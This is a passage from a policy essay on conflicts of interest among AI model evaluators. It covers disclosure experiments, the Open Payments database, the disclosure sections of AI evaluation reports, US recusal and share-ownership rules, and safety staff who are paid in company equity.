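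This seems to contradict the complaint that evaluators are too friendly with the companies, but both could be true. An evaluator might exaggerate how dangerous AI is in general and still be too quick to believe that her friends at one developer have the risks under control.

An evaluator's beliefs could affect how they treat the two break-ins that Ruth's model managed only after a hint. Someone who expects rapid progress might count both, reasoning that the next model will not need the hint. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype might discard them, or might have stopped testing after five failed attempts.

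An evaluator's belief in rapid AI progress can also benefit the developer. A high score on a hacking test alarms regulators, but it may impress investors and customers. Even without a financial stake, an evaluator who holds this belief could therefore overstate a model's abilities and help its developer sell it.

Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators may hold views about AI as long as those views do not "predetermine evaluation findings". This is the right standard, but it is hard to enforce, and they concede that ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI evaluators' beliefs affect their findings. Researchers could ask evaluators for their forecasts about AI and then give them all the same ambiguous test records. If the pessimists reached more alarming conclusions, that would show that beliefs affect findings,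 but not whose beliefs were distorting them.

### Treating each tie by what can be done about it

For overseers of AI, it would be more useful to sort friendships, past jobs and beliefs by the available remedy than to decide which count as conflicts of interest.

Family and household ties should count as conflicts, just as financial interests do. An evaluator should not assess a developer that employs her spouse or live-in partner, even if that person owns no shares in it. Close friendships are harder to define, so she should report them privately to someone who can move her to another assessment. Publishing evaluators' friendships would invade people's privacy and tell most readers little.

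A recent job should count as a conflict for a limited time, as under the legal cooling-off periods for officials. One reasonable rule would bar evaluators from assessing a former employer's models for two years and require them to disclose the job for four years, the period PNAS uses. The two-year limit is a judgement, but a developer's models and staff may have changed a great deal by then. An evaluator who is discussing a job with the developer should leave the assessment when the talks begin.

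Beliefs should not disqualify anyone. Bero and Grundy suggest that panel members write short statements of their background and views, so that whoever picks the panel can include people who disagree. AI evaluators could similarly record what they expect a test to show before they run it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to use several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and to let them publish their disagreements. That will achieve little if the organisations share funders and an outlook, so at least one should differ in both.

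Evaluators can also record a plan before testing begins, justify any later changes, and report exploratory findings separately, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend. Ruth would then have to decide, before she knew it would matter, whether to count a success that followed a hint. Her beliefs could still influence the plan, so a colleague who expects the opposite result should review it before the test. If she publishes her methods, and the test logs where that is safe, readers who disagree with her about AI can judge for themselves whether the two successes should count.

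## Does disclosure protect the people who rely on a judgement?

Disclosing a conflict of interest often does little for the people it is meant to protect, and in some experiments it left them worse off. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose, and listeners did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure is better at discouraging people from taking on a conflict, and it helps researchers and journalists who have a reliable record to search. Few AI evaluation reports have contained enough detail for either purpose.

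### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known experiment on disclosure used jars of coins. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published the findings in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design and results.

The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away, and could earn up to $5 for a close guess at its value. Advisers could examine each jar properly and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser gave an estimator a suggested value in writing.

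One group of advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and two other groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those two, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed this incentive to the estimator. Advisers also recorded their private estimates of the jar's value, with a bonus for accuracy. The true average value was $18.16.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
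|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers suggested about $3 more than they privately believed when their conflict was undisclosed, and about $7 more when it was disclosed. Estimators earned roughly a fifth less when they knew about the conflict, though that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

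The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only by accident. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pulled the average towards the true value, while individual guesses varied more. This also makes the experiment a poor test of discounting, because an estimator who sensibly discounted inflated advice could end up further from the right answer.

Cain and colleagues ran a second experiment with 261 people and four real houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. A later replication also found that disclosure increased exaggeration, but it found little sign that disclosure made the listeners' estimates worse. Pooling the two experiments did show that listeners lost money. The evidence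 that disclosure can make advice worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people who hear it.

### Why disclosure can backfire

One explanation is that disclosure may relieve the guilt most professionals feel about misleading a client, because the client has had fair warning. Cain and colleagues call this moral licensing. Advisers may also exaggerate on purpose because they expect listeners to discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both motives in follow-up experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

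The other explanation is that listeners discount too little. In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

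Suppose Ruth discloses her $40,000 of shares and reports that the model poses a low risk of helping with cyberattacks. Martin, who is on the developer's board, knows that he should trust the finding a little less, but he can't tell from the disclosure whether to read "low" as "medium" or as "low, probably". Ruth may feel that she has dealt with the problem, and be slightly less careful when she decides whether to discard the two break-ins that followed a hint.

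### Following advice that people distrust

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. They recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each chooser with an adviser. The chooser picked one of two dice lotteries, A or B. A had clearly better prizes, but some advisers got a turn of their own only if the chooser picked B.

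When these advisers recommended B without disclosing their interest, 53 percent of choosers took it. When they disclosed the interest, 81 percent did, even though choosers trusted the advice less. Choosers felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar, because "I gain if you choose B" sounds much like a request to choose B.

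*Insinuation Anxiety* (2018) adds another reason, which is that refusing the advice implies the adviser is biased. On a ferry to Connecticut, a man offered passengers $5 for filling in a survey, or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. When he recommended the ticket, 20 percent took it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42 percent did.

The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In one of the dice experiments, this cut compliance from 84 percent to 52 percent. Letting choosers change their minds after the adviser left had a similar effect.

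Most readers of an AI evaluation report never meet the evaluator, so this pressure matters less for them than for a patient in a doctor's office. It could still arise if Ruth met the board, recommended a second round of tests, and disclosed that her employer needed the fee. Sending the directors a written disclosure before the meeting, preferably from someone other than Ruth, would be an easy precaution.

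Disclosure can also make an adviser more persuasive. About 450 men watched a video of an actor playing a surgeon who described two treatments for prostate cancer. When he said that he was biased towards surgery and knew more about it, 74 percent chose surgery, compared with 65 percent when he didn't. Readers could similarly take a note that the lead evaluator spent four years at the developer as a credential. To some extent that experience is a credential, which makes it harder for readers to know how to respond to the disclosure.

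### When disclosure helps

In the coin-jar and house experiments, advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers reject it.

Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine of its 900 positions. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure backfired as before. Those who had to disclose overstated the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who did not. In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a reward for accuracy and a larger one for a big overestimate. Without disclosure, 63 percent chose the larger reward, compared with 33 percent of those who knew they would have to disclose the conflict. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advised people who got close to the right number rose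 from 14 to 35 percent.

In a third experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, but the listeners learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Readers of a real report may not notice that a statement is missing.

For AI evaluators, the distinction between avoidable and unavoidable conflicts is probably the most useful result in this literature. A disclosure rule that Ruth knows about in advance may persuade her not to own shares. But her employer has to depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model. Disclosure will not deter that conflict, and the experiments with unavoidable conflicts suggest that it might even make the evaluators less careful.

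Researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, cite three studies in which disclosure improved advice, but also warn that it can lead people to dismiss good advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, answer that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has a reputation to defend. But the criticism fits AI evaluation well, because an evaluator can defensibly discard a break-in that followed a hint, and no reader could be sure that the evaluator was lying.

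### Open Payments

The United States has tried disclosure on a large scale in medicine. Makers of drugs and medical devices must report what they give to doctors, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main public health insurance programmes, publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments.

Under the rules in CMS's *Data Collection*, the company, not the doctor, must report who received a payment or gift, how much it was worth and any related product. In 2026 the company can leave out anything worth less than $13.82, unless the total it gives that person over the year is more than $138.13. It must also report any shares that doctors or their close relatives hold in the company.

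The total for 2025 was $14.67 billion, according to CMS's *Data Overview*. Research payments were $9.50 billion, general payments such as meals, travel and consulting fees were $3.92 billion, and ownership interests were $1.25 billion. The 17 million records covered 667,898 doctors, as well as teaching hospitals and other clinicians such as nurse practitioners.

Recipients have about six weeks before publication to review their records and dispute mistakes. Beyond that, enforcement is fairly light. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) lists four completed audits, nine warning letters and no fines. A doctor has good reason to dispute a payment that never happened but none to point out one that the company forgot to report, so the records are probably better protected against false entries than against omissions.

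Disclosure has not stopped payments to doctors. General payments were $3.12 billion in 2018, about $4 billion in 2025 prices, so they have barely changed in real terms. In states whose laws made payments public before the national database existed, doctors who had taken less than $100 received less after publication, but those who had taken more than $100 received more.

The evidence on prescribing is mixed too. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues found in 2012 that disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia had little effect on whether doctors switched patients from branded to generic drugs. Tong Guo and colleagues later linked a Massachusetts disclosure law to fewer prescriptions in three classes of drug, but the law also restricted gifts, so the reduction may not be due to disclosure alone.

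Patients make little use of information about companies' payments to their doctors. In one study, only 8 percent of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website where the news organisation ProPublica lists these payments. The Cleveland Clinic studied 1,903 patients whose doctors had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year, and told a random selection of them about the payments in their appointment letters. Those patients ended up knowing more about their doctors' finances, but they trusted their doctors just as much and were no more likely to cancel their appointments.

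Patients may have thought that finding another specialist was too much trouble, or that their own doctor was an exception. Either way, they had no easy way to act on what they learned from the letter.

A national survey suggests a different problem. Relias Media's *Trust in Physicians Declined When Industry Ties Reported* describes how researchers questioned 1,388 people before Open Payments began publishing and again two years later, and found that trust in doctors had fallen. Losing trust only in heavily paid doctors could help people choose a doctor, but a general decline doesn't.

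The database has been far more valuable to researchers. DeJong and colleagues could match meals with prescriptions because companies had to report each meal.

### How much self-declaration leaves out

Open Payments also made it possible to check what doctors declare about themselves. Cain cites a 2001 survey for the claim that authors disclosed less than 1 percent of conflicts in scientific articles, but a survey of articles can't count the conflicts that authors did not disclose. Companies' records of payments can reveal many of them.

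In 2018 Cole Wayant and colleagues used the database to check oncologists who had published the trials behind newly approved cancer drugs. About a third had not fully disclosed payments from the trial's sponsor. The same year, José Baselga resigned as chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, within days of The New York Times and ProPublica reporting that he had received millions of dollars from health care companies and had left these ties out of dozens of articles.

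Some mismatches are innocent, because journals ask about different periods and kinds of payment, authors forget small benefits such as a lunch, and companies make mistakes in their reports. But a reader who relied on the article alone would still be misinformed about what its authors received. Nobody can run the same check on AI evaluators, because no database records what developers give them.

### Disclosure in AI evaluation reports

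*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. Only three covered how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those mostly described the contracts of people hired as a human comparison group, not the evaluators themselves. The reports averaged 0.15 out of 2 for thoroughness on this subject, the lowest score of nine categories. All 20 predate AEF-1, which calls for more disclosure, so recent reports are probably better.

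Staufer and colleagues propose that each report carry an "audit card", a structured statement of who did the evaluation and under what conditions. Their checklist includes the evaluators' relationships with the developer, earlier payments from it and financial interests in the system. It also covers confidentiality agreements, the form of payment, and how the developer found and selected the evaluators. Disclosing the selection process could expose a developer that shopped around for lenient evaluators.

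Canada's advice is less specific. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. Readers can then consider possible bias and decide whether they need further independent testing.

Neither proposal calls for disclosing the size of the payment. The audit card would show whether a fee was fixed or hourly, but not whether it was $5,000 or $5 million. "The developer supported this work" could mean that the developer paid for a train ticket or for half of the evaluator's budget. Disclosing the amount would also protect honest evaluators, since readers might otherwise assume the worst about a trivial tie. It is plausible but not established that amounts help expert readers discount a judgement correctly, since no experiment described here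 tested this.

ISED's point about further testing suggests that people who can order another test should get the disclosure before they decide, even if everyone else reads it later. A board can commission a second evaluation before it approves a release, and a regulator may be able to demand one. Someone who uses the model at work usually can't order one, much like the Cleveland Clinic's patients.

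Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators' disclosures are hard to verify, and note that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action. A simpler option, modelled on Open Payments, is to make the payer report too. Each frontier developer could publish a yearly list of what it gave to each evaluator, including fees, grants, free model use and travel. There are so few developers and evaluators that the whole record might run to a few hundred lines, which a journalist could compare with the evaluators' own statements in an afternoon.

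The list would have to be compulsory, because the companies with the most embarrassing entries would be the least likely to volunteer them. Contracts would also have to allow disclosure from the start, which Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath did not.

### A model disclosure entry

The entry below is for an invented evaluation by Ruth's employer.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fee for this evaluation | $300,000, fixed in advance and paid by the developer |
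| All money from the developer in the past 12 months | $750,000, or 15 percent of the evaluator's income |
| Free model use in the past 12 months, at list price | $560,000, of which $60,000 was for this evaluation and $500,000 for the evaluator's own software work |
| Shares held by staff and their households | The lead evaluator sold $40,000 of the developer's shares two weeks before testing began; nobody else on the team held any |
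| Past jobs and job talks | One of the five testers worked for the developer until 2023; no one is discussing a job with it |
| Selection | The developer approached this evaluator directly and did not invite other bids |
| Access | Three weeks with a version close to the planned release; no access to the model's internals |
| The developer's editing rights | It saw the draft for seven days and could remove trade secrets, but could not approve the report or block it |
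| Changes the developer requested | Six cuts; the evaluator accepted four, and none of them affected a finding |
| Right to withdraw | The developer could have ended the evaluation early, but the evaluator could then have announced this |
| Future work | The two are negotiating a further evaluation worth about $400,000 |

In this example, the free model use is worth almost twice the fee, and most of it is unrelated to the evaluation. It would be easy to leave out of the disclosure because no money changes hands. Listing use for the evaluation separately from other use avoids penalising an evaluator for running many tests.

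Small teams may worry about privacy, since everyone at the office would know who owned the shares. The public entry could give a range, such as $25,000 to $50,000, while an independent reviewer kept the exact figure and the name. Developers may also object to disclosing fees that reveal an unannounced product. Open Payments addresses this concern by letting companies ask to delay publication of some research payments for up to four years. That would be too long in AI, where the model might be out of use by then, so any delay should end on the day the developer releases it.

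## When is recusal enough, and when must people sell or stay out?

Recusal is enough when a conflict affects only one decision and someone else can make it. It works poorly for people who regularly oversee frontier developers, because there are few such companies, many decisions affect all of them, and a shareholder in one may profit when a rival does badly. People in those posts should usually sell their shares. If they can't sell, they should stay out of the post until they can.

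### The US conflict law, step by step

Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* bars executive branch officials from taking part in government matters that affect their own finances. It applies to part-time special government employees as well as permanent staff. If Ruth moved to CAISI and kept her $40,000 of the developer's shares, an ethics officer there would have to decide whose interests count, what kind of matter she was working on, how much she took part in it and whether it could affect the shares' value.

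Ruth's own interests count, along with those of her husband, her minor children and any general business partner. The interests of any organisation she serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee also count, as do those of anyone with whom she is negotiating a job. Shares owned by her adult son or her best friend don't count. Her husband's salary from the developer might not count either, if he owns no shares and her work would not affect his job or pay, but she would still have to consider a separate federal rule on impartiality.

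The law covers only a "particular matter". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines this as a matter that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a distinct and identifiable group. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies is a particular matter, but a change to safety rules for every employer in the country is not. A test of one model therefore qualifies, and so does an audit requirement for all frontier developers, since they are a much smaller group than meat packers. A national plan for AI and economic growth probably falls outside the law, even though it could be worth more to developers than any single test.

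The rule applies only if Ruth also takes part "personally and substantially". Running the test, advising on it, or actively supervising a subordinate who runs it all count, but minor administrative help does not. In one of the regulations' examples, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company her agency is investigating may still tell the investigators whether the agency has room to hire more staff.

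Finally, the matter must have a close causal link to the shares and a real possibility of causing a gain or loss. The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant at this stage. A test that could delay a launch would normally meet this condition.

If all this applies, Ruth has to stay out of the matter. She recuses herself by not working on it. She usually doesn't have to file a written statement, so outsiders may have no record to check.

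### Exemptions, waivers and tax relief

The law exempts some small holdings, so an official may own up to $15,000 of a company's publicly traded stock and still work on a case that involves the company. The limit was $5,000 until the Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised it, and inflation has since cut the value of the new limit by more than 40 percent. In mid-2026, the office's *Public Participation Opportunities*, which lists its current rulemaking, listed no pending change to the exemptions. Separate limits apply to rules that affect a whole industry, so an official drafting a rule for all developers could not rely on the $15,000 figure.

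The rules are more generous for funds. An official can own any amount of a diversified mutual fund (one with no stated policy of concentrating on a particular industry) and still work on matters that affect companies in it. If the official owns funds that concentrate on the affected sector, those holdings can total no more than $50,000. In the regulations' example, a health official with $35,000 in a health-care fund can help revise payments to hospitals and doctors, but she would lose the exemption if her husband had another $40,000 in a similar fund.

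An agency can also grant a waiver, as the White House did for David Sacks, but it must do so in writing before the official acts. The agency may consider how large the holding is relative to the official's total wealth, how much discretion the official has, and whether a change of duties would solve the problem. It may not rely on the official's good character, which fits Thompson's view that conflict rules should judge circumstances rather than people. Anyone can request a copy of a waiver, although the agency may withhold some details.

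Officials who have to sell can defer capital gains tax by getting a certificate of divestiture. They must get the certificate before selling and then put the proceeds into US government bonds or a diversified fund. The tax is due when they sell the new investment.

### An official with 5,000 Anthropic shares

An official at CAISI who owned 5,000 Anthropic shares would hold $415,000 of stock at the $83 offer price, almost 28 times the $15,000 limit. She could work on a test of Claude if she sold all but 180 shares, worth $14,940. But if the price then rose by a dollar, those shares would be worth $15,120 and she would be over the limit again. The FDA sometimes lets staff monitor their investments to keep them below the exempt amount, but selling everything would be simpler with a share price as volatile as a newly listed AI company's.

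If she kept all 5,000 shares, she would have to stay out of every test of Anthropic's models and probably out of work on any rule aimed at frontier developers. She could still work on broad economic policy, but CAISI did not hire her to do that.

A waiver would depend heavily on her total wealth, as it can for the FDA's advisers. If she had $1 million, the shares would be more than 40 percent of it, and an agency could hardly call them too small to matter. If she had $100 million, they would be less than half a percent.

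Selling would cost her less than she might fear. If she was an early investor who paid $3 a share, her gain would be $400,000, and she would owe $80,000 in tax at a 20 percent rate. With a certificate, she could postpone that tax and move the whole $415,000 into a diversified fund. She would give up any extra profit from Anthropic's future growth, but the sale is meant to remove her financial interest in that growth.

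The rule is much stricter for unlisted shares, because the small-holding exemption covers only publicly traded stock. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, an official with 100 shares worth $8,300 could not have used it. Two days later, the same holding would have been well within the limit. One justification is that private shares are hard to value, so an official could easily understate their worth. They are also hard to get rid of, which ties their owner to the company for longer. Still, an official with one share in a private developer has to ask for a waiver, while a colleague with $14,000 of stock in a listed developer does not.

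### Five members and four developers

Suppose a five-member government panel oversees four developers, A, B, C and D. Priya owns shares in A and B, Tom in A, Lucía in B and C, and Kofi in D. Helen owns none. Each holding is worth $100,000, well above any exemption for small holdings, and nobody has a waiver. At first, members step aside only when the panel discusses a company whose shares they own.

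| Decision | Members who step aside | Members who vote | Voters who own a rival's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Priya, Tom | Lucía, Kofi, Helen | 2 of 3 |
| Developer B | Priya, Lucía | Tom, Kofi, Helen | 2 of 3 |
| Developer C | Lucía | Priya, Tom, Kofi, Helen | 3 of 4 |
| Developer D | Kofi | Priya, Tom, Lucía, Helen | 3 of 4 |
| A rule for all four | Priya, Tom, Lucía, Kofi | Helen | None |

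The panel seems to work as long as it considers one company at a time, since at least three members can always vote. But only Helen could vote on a rule for the whole industry. Most panels would need at least three members for a valid vote, so the four shareholders would probably have to seek waivers or sell. A panel that oversees forty unrelated companies could go years without this problem, but with four developers it would arise the first time anyone proposed a common testing standard.

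The last column shows a problem with the votes on single companies too. Recusal removes everyone who would lose money if Developer A had to delay a model, but two of the three remaining voters, Lucía and Kofi, own shares in its rivals. They would gain if the delay sent A's customers to B, C and D. The recusals might therefore make a panel that looked too lenient toward A too harsh.

That influence could go either way. A severe finding about A could frighten investors in all four developers, or set a precedent for testing D next, so Kofi might want leniency for A to protect D. In either case, his shares give him a reason to care about something other than whether A's model is safe, and nobody can correct for his bias without knowing its direction.

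Section 208 can cover a stake in a company's rival if a decision about the company would directly and predictably affect that stake. Under the regulations, a non-voting industry representative who owns stock in one maker of eye implants can discuss a competitor's implant only because of a special exemption. If an ethics officer decided that every ruling on one developer predictably affected the other three, Priya, Tom, Lucía and Kofi would have to step aside from all five decisions, leaving Helen as the only voter.

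If the four members sold their shares, all five panel members could vote on every decision, which no arrangement of recusals would allow. The panel would also keep the expertise for which the four were presumably appointed.

US conflict rules can be more lenient toward employees on advisory committees than toward shareholders. A special government employee on such a committee may work on general rules that affect a private employer, as long as the rules affect that employer only as part of its class. In one example, a drug company's chemist helps write standards for AIDS vaccine trials while the company is developing a vaccine. By the same reasoning, an engineer employed by Developer A who owned no shares might advise on a rule for all four developers, although Tom, who has never worked there, could not.

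That exemption may not cover so small a group. Under the regulations, a professor on leave in a similar case gets no exemption because only two or three universities are likely to win a grant, so each has a distinct interest. Four developers look more like those universities than like the drug industry. But an official could reasonably disagree, so a panel that wanted to exclude developers' employees would do better to write that into its own rules.

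### Where owning the shares is forbidden

Auditors of American listed companies face a stricter rule than most officials. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule 2-01 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), an accounting firm is not independent if the firm, anyone in a covered role or that person's immediate family has any direct investment in the client. Covered roles include the audit team and its supervisors. The rule has no $15,000 allowance, so even one share disqualifies the firm.

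The rule is less harsh in other respects. An auditor can own up to 5 percent of a diversified fund that invests in the client. Someone who inherits shares in a client has up to 30 days to dispose of them after learning of the inheritance and gaining the right to sell. When a firm takes on a new client, its people must sell any shares in that client before the firm signs the contract or starts work, whichever comes first.

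If Ruth were an auditor and her husband kept a few of the developer's shares, she might protect her firm's independence by recusing herself before the audit began. If the shares were discovered halfway through the audit, all of it could be in doubt. The firm therefore has a strong commercial reason to check its staff's investments. An evaluator lacks that reason if the only consequence of a conflict is a line in a disclosure statement.

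The FDA bans its employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in companies that it regulates significantly. The FDA's *Fact Sheet* defines these as companies that get at least 10 percent of their annual sales from products the FDA regulates. A company without such sales also counts if it is developing a regulated product or works mainly in a regulated field. The ban also covers private companies and funds that concentrate on the industry.

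There are exceptions. Employees whose jobs do not require a financial disclosure report can, under certain conditions, hold less than $15,000 in a regulated company. Staff can keep a pension from a former employer if it does not require them to recuse themselves from the central parts of their job. The agency may also allow a holding in exceptional circumstances, but receiving the shares by gift, inheritance or marriage does not qualify.

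The FDA justifies the ban on the grounds that its staff's decisions affect major sectors of the economy. That argument is at least as strong for CAISI, whose tests could affect a handful of very large companies. But the 10 percent test would work poorly for AI. It would cover Anthropic but could miss a developer that gets most of its sales from advertising. An AI agency would do better to publish a list of developers and add companies, such as Amazon, whose stakes in a developer are large enough to matter.

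The FDA's policy of letting employees comply by transferring prohibited shares to someone other than a spouse or minor child is also too lenient to copy. If Ruth gave her shares to her adult son, she would almost certainly still care what they were worth.

### Do share bans drive people away?

The best test of this comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research. In February 2005 its director, Elias Zerhouni, announced a ban on consulting for drug companies and a $15,000 limit on researchers' shares in drug and biotech companies (Bloom 2005, *NIH consulting ban a matter of ethics*). An association of the agency's scientists warned that the share limits would drive people out.

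James Battey, who headed an NIH institute and the agency's stem cell programme, said he would leave because a family trust would break the rules, but later changed his mind, according to Relias Media's *NIH’s new ethics reform stirs up trouble in house*. NIH then softened its rule so that only senior staff had to sell drug shares, according to a headline carried with the Pink Sheet's *Conflict Of Interest Rule Mandates Annual Reporting By FDA Employees* (2005).

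MM+M reported that 39 percent of tenured and tenure-track scientists in an agency survey were looking for other work or considering leaving because of the rules. Nearly three quarters of the scientists thought the rules would make recruitment and retention harder. The Scientist's *Ethics rules may hurt NIH staffing* reported that 73 percent of employees in the same survey expected the rules to improve the agency's credibility with the public, so many evidently expected both effects.

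However, Zerhouni said that scientists had resigned and retired in 2005 at about the same rate as in the previous several years, according to Relias Media's *Scientists quitting NIH over conflict of interest rules*. This is better evidence than the survey, because people can threaten to leave without doing so. But it covers only the first year and leaves out people who never applied. When researchers surveyed NIH scientists again in late 2008 and early 2009, 80 percent of those who replied still found the rules too restrictive, and 77 percent thought they hindered the agency's work.

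The share limits are hard to blame for much of this, because the consulting ban arrived at the same time and took away income that scientists could earn every year, whereas people who sell shares get paid for them. NIH's experience still suggests a sensible compromise for AI: require sales from people who make or supervise safety judgements, and apply a lighter rule to everyone else. But an AI agency might lose more people than the few NIH apparently lost, since a researcher leaving a developer may have far more money at stake.

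### Shares that are hard to sell

People who are told to sell their shares in a private developer often can't do so right away, because the company restricts transfers and lets employees sell only at occasional events. Even after a company lists, early shareholders commonly have to wait several months to sell. An official in this position could promise to sell at the first opportunity and recuse herself until then, but only if the opportunity is close and her job includes enough work that doesn't involve the company. Otherwise she should start the job later.

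Unvested awards are shares that an employee will receive only by staying for a set time, so she cannot sell them yet. An employee who leaves a developer for CAISI usually forfeits them, which removes the conflict but costs her a lot of money. If the company lets her keep them, she will have a continuing stake in it and a reason to be grateful to it when she becomes an official. The agency should require her to give up the award, or keep her off matters involving that developer until she has received and sold the shares.

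Tax relief does not cover every kind of award. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a Commerce Department employee who must sell shares he got by exercising options. He cannot get a certificate of divestiture because the gain counts as ordinary income. CAISI is part of the same department and recruits from companies that pay in shares and options, so its staff could easily face this problem. Congress could extend the relief to such awards for people entering AI safety posts. This would cost taxpayers something, but less than losing a good tester or keeping one who could not test the main models.

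Index funds are easy to sell but hard to do without. Suppose an official has $1 million in a broad fund, and Anthropic makes up 2 percent of it. She indirectly owns $20,000 of Anthropic, which is more than the $15,000 limit for direct holdings. The exemption for diversified funds lets her ignore that holding. But if a third of the fund's value depended on the AI industry, her stake in the industry would be more than $300,000.

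The exemption is still reasonable for decisions about a single company. If a harsh test cut Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, she would lose $2,000, or 0.2 percent of her savings. The exemption is harder to justify for a rule that might slow the whole industry. But a ban on index funds would exclude nearly everyone with a pension. It would be better to limit funds that concentrate on technology or AI, and to ask members who write industry-wide rules to disclose unusually large fund holdings.

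### Which evaluators should own no shares?

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, while other members of the team would have to disclose what they own. Ruth would have to sell her shares if she led the audit, but a junior colleague with the same $40,000 stake could keep it and disclose it.

The proposal follows the principle that a conflict is more serious when the person has more discretion, and it avoids excluding a useful specialist over a small holding. But the title of lead auditor is only a rough guide to who exercises judgement. If the junior colleague decides whether the two break-ins that followed a hint should count, the lead auditor may never learn there was a choice. AEF-1 already asks any evaluator with direct equity to withdraw, and the securities rule covers the whole audit team. An AI audit should do the same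 for everyone who designs tests, scores them or interprets the results, and require only disclosure from people who maintain the computers or arrange the meetings.

Charnock and colleagues argue against excluding every evaluator who has a conflict of interest. They want evaluators to work inside developers continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and cover the monitoring of AI agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment. They expect this work to require broader and more demanding expertise over time. Banning everyone with a past or present tie could leave too few people to do it.

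A ban on direct shareholdings would do little to worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators, because an evaluator can sell listed shares in a day and keep her expertise. Former employees who still own private shares are harder cases because they may not be able to sell. At least until they can, they could advise the evaluators on how the company's systems work and leave the conclusions to others.

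### Safety staff who are paid in shares

The same question divides people who work on safety inside the companies. In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to work on Claude's character and the principles that guide it. In an online discussion of the move, a critic asked why he was comfortable taking equity. The critic argued that someone in that job should make sure he would not lose a great deal of money if he concluded that training or releasing a model was unsafe.

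Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would largely remove it. He thought the shares could distort his beliefs about whether a model was safe, or make him prefer a decision that was good for shareholders and bad for the world. But he also thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to give money away, and he gave weight to his own freedom, his family and projects he might want to fund. He planned to accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the role.

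Another Anthropic employee gave a more confident defence of holding shares. This employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity, and could not remember ever thinking about their value when arguing for something that would cost the company money. The employee thought social surroundings distort people's judgement far more than shares do. Evaluators' friendships lend that point some support, but it is no reason to keep shares, particularly when shares are easier to give up. The rest of the defence is weak evidence, because the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment also noticed very little of their own bias.

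A better argument for letting employees hold shares is that shares can help them persuade colleagues. An employee who says a launch should wait, and who will lose money if it does, may be more convincing to colleagues who will lose money too. But outsiders have less reason to be reassured when that employee says a launch is safe, because the employee stands to gain from it. Someone whose job includes reassuring the public would be more credible if they owned no shares.

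Carlsmith also pointed out that one person refusing equity is different from a general policy of refusing it. Shares make up much of the pay at AI companies. If people expected safety staff to give them up without compensation, some good researchers would work on making models more capable instead. That would be a bad result even if the remaining safety staff were free of this conflict.

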